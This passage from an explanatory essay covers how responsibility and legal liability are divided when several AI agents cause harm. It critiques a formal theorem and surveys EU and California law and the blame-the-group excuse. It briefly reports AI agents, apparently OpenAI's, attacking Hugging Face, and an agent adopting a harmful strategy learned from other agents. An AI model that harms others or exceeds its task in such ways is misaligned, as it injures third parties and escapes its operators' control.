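For a loop of three agents, the threshold is about 0.67. With the figures chosen for the hospital example, Λ is 0.175 and the shares of responsibility could add up to as much as 2.475, well above the 1 needed to assign all of it. In the trading example, Λ is 0.621 and the limit is 1.137. If Λ rises to 0.7, the limit drops to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Removing the loop helps, but extra audits help only if they reduce the agents' autonomy. If officials review an AI system's drafts before acting, and the system doesn't adapt to their responses during the same decision, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the system is.

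The foreseeability condition is hard to accept. A driver who looks at her phone may have one chance in a thousand of hitting someone. If she does, she can bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility under this condition, and the rest may belong to nobody. So the four conditions can fail even in an ordinary road accident that involves no AI or feedback loop.

The derivation also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that autonomy limits how much a member can learn about the outcome from its information, and conclude that it also limits the probability the member can give to that outcome. But if a loop produces the same bad result 95 per cent of the time, every member can expect that result with 95 per cent confidence, even if they know nothing about what the others are thinking. Their simulations of 3,000 random groups matched the formula, but as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge, this checks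 that the model is consistent and doesn't show that it describes real systems.

The formula makes responsibility easier to divide in larger loops because each extra member can take a share, which is the opposite of what the problem of many hands would lead us to expect. The theorem is more useful for showing that some attractive rules for sharing blame can't all be satisfied at once. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if the group as a whole need only have caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members. Courts already do something similar when they hold each of several wrongdoers liable for an entire harm, which helps the victim without requiring proof that the wrongdoers were a single agent.

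### Liability for harm from several agents

Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most countries only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can be liable. A team of AI agents therefore can't be sued merely because an engineer analyses it as one agent. An AI agent also isn't an "agent" in the legal sense, meaning someone with authority to act for another. Better Markets' *When the machine decides liability* cites the law professor Deborah DeMott on this point and argues that the company that gives an AI system authority to act is still liable.

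According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), no major jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on liability for autonomous agents' actions by the middle of 2026. Courts apply older rules by analogy, with inconsistent results. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

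That law doesn't say which company should pay when several companies' agents are involved. Anita Srinivasan, a different author from the one who led the coding experiments, discusses a case in which company X's coordinator agent passes a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. She finds problems with three existing doctrines:

- A company that assembles a product can be liable for its parts, but X never chose Y's or Z's agents. Its coordinator picked them while doing the task.
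- An employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The rule needs someone who authorised the work, and no person authorised this combination of agents.
- A court can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable, but it needs evidence of what each contributed. Most systems don't record what agents pass to each other.

She proposes compulsory records of every handover, a verifiable identity for each agent, and clear rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the coordinator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give victims someone to sue and give X a reason to make its coordinator choose partners carefully. The presumption could be harsh on X if Z's agent caused the harm and only Z has the evidence, so there is good reason to introduce the records first.

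Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would use such records to find where an agent departed from the task its user authorised. This works best when there is a clear point of departure. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent on a platform for AI agents picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents. Even a complete record might show only thousands of small influences, and no person's choice that led to the result.

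The EU has separate rules for compensation and prevention. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and lets victims claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was at fault. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and warns that defects may be hard to prove in systems that adapt. Proof may be harder still if several agents each worked as their makers intended. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

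The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

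The AI Act mainly imposes duties before harm occurs, and it doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated things, the model and the system built on it. The providers of the model and the system, and the organisation that deploys the system, can each have different duties. A company that sells a managed team of agents as one product would presumably be the provider of one system, while three companies' agents that meet during a task would remain three systems.

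Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that this division assumes stable systems and clear roles, and that agents make it harder for each company to know what the others know. They don't think requiring providers to disclose information solves the problem of many hands. The strictest duties also apply only to high-risk uses, starting in December 2027 and August 2028 according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Under a voluntary code, each developer of general-purpose models should decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks its risks (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). This can prevent gaps inside one company, but it doesn't assign anyone to watch how several companies' agents interact.

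### Blaming the group

If investigators conclude that a group of AI agents acted as one agent, its developers and operators may blame the group itself. The group has no money to pay compensation and can't be punished, so victims could be left with nothing, and developers would have less reason to prevent the next accident.

The best reply is that a unit of analysis need not bear liability. Suppose a farmer's two dogs kill a neighbour's sheep by hunting together. Someone trying to prevent another attack needs to know that they hunt as a pair, because either dog might be harmless alone. But the farmer can owe the neighbour for the sheep whether the dogs acted together or separately. Similarly, OpenAI was in charge of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whether they formed one agent, several project teams or no group agent.

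This reply doesn't remove the worry completely, because the choice of unit can affect what counts as foreseeable. An operator accused of carelessness might argue that nobody could have predicted a new collective agent. That argument would be weak if the operator's own hazard analysis had warned that the agents might act together. Naming the group as a possible agent can therefore make it harder for the operator to escape blame if done before an accident, but may make it easier if first done afterwards.

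Treating the agents as separate also creates an excuse, because Companies X, Y and Z could each show that their own agent followed its instructions and blame the others for the result. An analyst can make both excuses harder to use by assigning every constraint to a named person or company. In the fraud example, the operator would be responsible for being able to stop all nine agents, and a named engineer for keeping the coders on the same data format.
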